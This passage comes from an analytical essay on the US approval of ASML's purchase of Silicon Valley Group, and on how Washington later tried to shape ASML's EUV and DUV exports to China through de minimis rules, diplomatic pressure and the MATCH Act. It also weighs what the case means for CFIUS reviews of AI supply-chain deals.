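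The government could also have backed the wrong technology. In 1997 a Sematech task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates for next-generation lithography. *How ASML Got EUV* (Potter, 2025) reports that, by some estimates, IBM alone had spent more than $1 billion on X-ray lithography, which never replaced ordinary lithography in large-scale production.

Japan's experience is the closest thing to a test of whether an independent SVG could have built EUV machines. The Japanese government supported EUV research by Nikon and Canon, which were both much larger than SVG in lithography, and both gave up. SVG would have had one advantage over them in its access to the American laboratories. Miller doubts that any country can do this alone, and Letzing's *The global chip industry's complicated contours are decades in the making* reports his view that going it alone in chips has never worked.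 An American SVG could have bought lasers from Trumpf and perhaps mirrors from Zeiss, so it would not have had to go it alone. But Zeiss was already ASML's partner, so SVG would have needed either a share of Zeiss's limited output or its own mirror supplier. With steady public money and Intel's orders, SVG might have become a second source of EUV machines, but it is much harder to see how it could have replaced ASML.

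## How Washington influences ASML without owning it, and what the case is used to argue

The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a machine, under European Union rules and some national measures. Washington has no vote in that decision, but it can try to persuade the Dutch or claim authority over ASML's machines because they contain American parts and technology.

### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

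The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, says American-made goods stay under US export law wherever they are. ASML gets light sources from Cymer in San Diego and other parts from the former Silicon Valley Group plant in Connecticut, so Washington could forbid it to put these parts in machines for China. Cutting off ASML's supply of the parts completely would be a much stronger threat but a less believable one, since Intel and other chipmakers with American factories need the same machines.

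The de minimis rule can bring the whole machine under US law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734* (2025), the exporter works out

US share = value of controlled US content / value of the machine × 100

An American part counts as controlled only if exporting it on its own to the same destination would require a licence. For most goods going to China, the threshold is 25 per cent.

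Take an EUV machine worth $150 million, which puts the threshold at $37.5 million. Suppose that it contains $45 million of American parts, of which $30 million are controlled. American parts then make up 30 per cent of its value, but the share that counts is only 20 per cent, and ASML needs no US licence. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the same machine would need one. With a threshold of zero, a single controlled part would be enough. (The values of the parts are invented for the example.)

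In 1999 ASML promised to buy 55 per cent of its EUV components from American suppliers, but Washington did not enforce the promise. If components account for half of the machine's price, keeping the promise would have put about $41 million of American parts into it. That would have passed the 25 per cent threshold if at least nine tenths of those parts, by value, were subject to US export controls. Washington may therefore have lost more legal authority over EUV by not enforcing the promise than by approving the purchase of SVG.

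The foreign direct product rule can cover foreign-made goods that contain no American parts, if a company made them with US technology or software or in a plant that relies on US equipment. In principle the rule reaches almost any chipmaking machine, but politics has limited its use. When the United States extended it to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan because it preferred those governments to impose controls themselves.

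### The EUV machine that never shipped

The first serious test came in 2018, when the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) reports that US officials looked for a way to block the sale. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that it fell short of the 25 per cent threshold.

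US officials then tried persuasion. They held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. In July 2019 Rutte visited the White House and received an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

The audit is not public. Two people told Reuters that it took place, but only one gave the result. That result fits what Washington did next. The administration used the Secretary of State and a classified report to press the Dutch government, which it would hardly have needed to do if it could have refused a licence. It also considered lowering the threshold. The Dutch government never confirmed that it acted because of American pressure, though the timing makes this likely. ASML says it has never shipped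 an EUV machine to China.

### Immersion machines and repairs

Persuasion took longer with DUV machines, which ASML was already selling to China in large numbers. From September 2023 the Dutch government required a licence to export the more advanced immersion models. ASML had licences to ship some of these until January 2024 but cancelled some shipments at the request of US officials, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*.

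Washington also claimed legal authority over some of ASML's sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) set the de minimis threshold at zero for certain older immersion machines going to advanced Chinese chip factories, so any controlled US content brought a machine under US export rules. The rule applied only if the exporting country had no export control of its own on the machine. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for those models, which gave Washington the control it wanted and returned the licensing decision to The Hague.

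The US and Dutch governments have not settled whether to limit ASML's maintenance of its machines in China. The Biden administration reached a handshake agreement with The Hague to limit it, but the Dutch backed away after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, two former officials told Fortune (2025). US rules stop the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories. ASML still can, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of the bill now before Congress by the policy newsletter ChinaTalk.

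### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that allies must not "undermine US export controls by backfilling". He threatened unilateral action if the Netherlands and Japan did not comply (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*).

The House China committee made a similar complaint in a report that October. It found that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest toolmakers, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Much of this trade was legal. The committee blamed differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules, and wanted allies to adopt broader bans. But three of the five toolmakers are American, so foreign ownership explains only part of the problem.

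The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would turn Kessler's threat into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the version first introduced, works as follows:

1. Within 60 days, US agencies list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls should cover. The list must include all immersion machines, however old.
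2. The agencies meanwhile ask allied governments to adopt matching controls, including a ban on servicing the listed factories.
3. After 150 days, or up to 240 with a waiver, the agencies must impose US controls on exports from any allied country that has not done so.
4. If that country later adopts the controls itself, the agencies may lift the American ones.

The bill would give the United States authority over foreign machines by setting the de minimis threshold for US content at zero. It also covers machines that contain chips made with US technology, as nearly all modern machines do. An audit of US content like the one in 2019 would no longer determine whether US controls apply.

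A June 2026 report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suspected an EUV machine had reached China strained relations further. In *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Shah, Dey and Peverieri report that ASML denied this and said it had not shipped any parts "specially designed" for such a machine either. US officials said they had evidence that ASML had sent Chinese customers transport equipment and other components for use with EUV systems, but TechSpot reports that they declined to provide records. ASML's position is more convincing on the machine itself, because an EUV machine weighs 180 tons and ASML says customers cannot move one without its help. The claim about components is harder to judge, because equipment can be useful for EUV without being specially designed for it.

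The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, on 23 June. Its trade minister signed the declaration in Washington the same week the Dutch were lobbying there against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The Dutch evidently accept the aim of keeping chip supply chains among allies, but they don't accept that the US has the right to decide what ASML may sell.

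Their objections grew sharper as the bill advanced. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) comes from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state media outlet with an obvious interest in the dispute, but it quotes named officials. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

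On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had softened the terms so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines, instead of being banned from servicing them. Congress had not passed the package by 5 December. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China.

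ChinaTalk is cautious about how much the original servicing ban would achieve. Some experts think China's most advanced factories would lose the use of their machines within a year. But most of ASML's service engineers in China are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Spare parts would be harder to replace, and China has no good substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

Allies could also refuse to comply. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is less likely to fail this way, because it follows years of negotiation and threatens the profits of a few companies rather than Europe's energy supply.

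### Whether allied ownership worked

One reading of this history is that relying on an ally worked. ASML made EUV a commercial success after Nikon and Canon had given up, chipmakers in the United States and allied countries can buy the machines, and the Dutch have kept them from China. Miller comes closest to this view. He thinks critics of the 2001 approval were right about where EUV would end up, but he doubts that any country can build advanced chips alone. Sefcovic and the Dutch ministers defend cooperation between allies too, but they cite ASML's position today rather than the 2001 sale.

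The opposite reading is that the United States gave up industrial capacity and must now negotiate for what it could otherwise have ordered. Tonelson made this argument before the sale went through, warning that US export law would have little power over ASML's activities abroad. The dispute over servicing supports him. Washington could order Applied Materials, Lam and KLA to stop servicing equipment, but years of talks have not gotten ASML to do the same.

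Supporters of the MATCH Act use the same evidence, but they want to control allied companies rather than own them. Neither the bill as introduced nor ChinaTalk's analysis mentions the 2001 approval, and the arguments in both are based only on ASML's later position.

Tonelson was right about export law, but if Washington had blocked the sale, it could at best have given orders to SVG while bargaining with the Dutch government over ASML. The purchase even increased American influence in one respect, because it gave ASML a factory in Connecticut that its machines still depend on.

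American ownership also does not guarantee that Washington will restrict a company's sales. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American, and Washington still allows sales of its H200 chips to China case by case. According to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied with White House support in 2025 against a bill to restrict such sales. Since 2019, the Dutch government has been stricter about EUV sales to China than Washington has been about Nvidia's chips.

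The stronger criticism of the 2001 approval is that Washington could have asked for a say over ASML's future exports in return, since ASML badly wanted the purchase. A condition that covered only SVG's own machines would have achieved little, because ASML soon discontinued them. A condition that covered EUV might have secured ASML's agreement to much of what the MATCH Act seeks to impose, although ASML could have abandoned the purchase instead.

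### In what sense the approval is a precedent

CFIUS judges each takeover on its own facts, and its past decisions do not bind it. The approval of ASML's purchase therefore gives the next Dutch buyer no legal claim to the same treatment. The law keeps the companies' filings confidential, and the government did not publish reasons that a later review could follow. The case is a precedent only as an analogy, and its value depends on how closely a new case resembles it.

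The law has also changed. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended CFIUS's authority to some minority investments, lengthened the first review from 30 to 45 days and required filing for some deals involving critical technology. ASML would probably have to file for the same purchase today because of Tinsley's defence work.

The 2018 reform also allowed CFIUS to favor certain allies. It listed Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as excepted foreign states in 2020 and added New Zealand in 2022. Qualifying investors from these countries are exempt from review of their minority investments and from mandatory filing. The Netherlands was not among the four, but being listed would not have helped ASML much, because CFIUS can still review any purchase that gives a foreign company control.

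In 2022 President Biden told CFIUS to consider a deal's effect on supply chains and on American leadership in fields such as microelectronics and AI, as well as the buyer's ties to third countries. CFIUS would therefore consider Tonelson's worries about ASML's partners and customers more fully now.

President Trump's investment policy of February 2025 promised a faster process for investors from allied countries if they kept their distance from China. It is unclear whether large sales to China would count against a company like ASML. The policy also favored conditions that a company can meet by a set date over open-ended ones. A requirement to sell a subsidiary like Tinsley would fit that preference, but a lasting promise about exports would not.

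Faster treatment does not guarantee approval or light terms. In January 2025 Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, even though Japan is another close ally. Trump allowed it in June, after Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of investment and gave the US government a "golden share" with a veto over decisions such as moving production abroad. That is far more government involvement than the Defense Department would accept over Tinsley.

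### How well the analogy fits AI supply chains

Officials in 2001 understandably missed the importance of EUV, which was still unproven. The importance of a leading AI chip designer would be obvious to officials reviewing its sale today. The comparison with SVG better fits a supplier of lasers or optical parts, which may seem easy to replace until a new generation of chips depends on it.

The Dutch record also suggests that an ally's commercial stake in China is a better test than its general loyalty. The Netherlands gave way over a single $150 million machine but has resisted over a business that brings in about a fifth of ASML's revenue. If an AI supplier were for sale, the test would be how much the buyer earns, or could earn, in China.

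SVG was weak enough that blocking its sale might have saved very little, and this is the hardest part of the case to apply to other companies. If a profitable AI company had several American bidders, the government could refuse a foreign buyer without putting the technology at risk.

It also matters whether the company being sold is the last American one in its field. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank bought Ampere Computing, a loss-making American designer of server processors, for $6.5 billion. Like SVG, Ampere had weak finances, but Intel and AMD still make server processors. After SVG was sold, no American company was left that could build an EUV machine.
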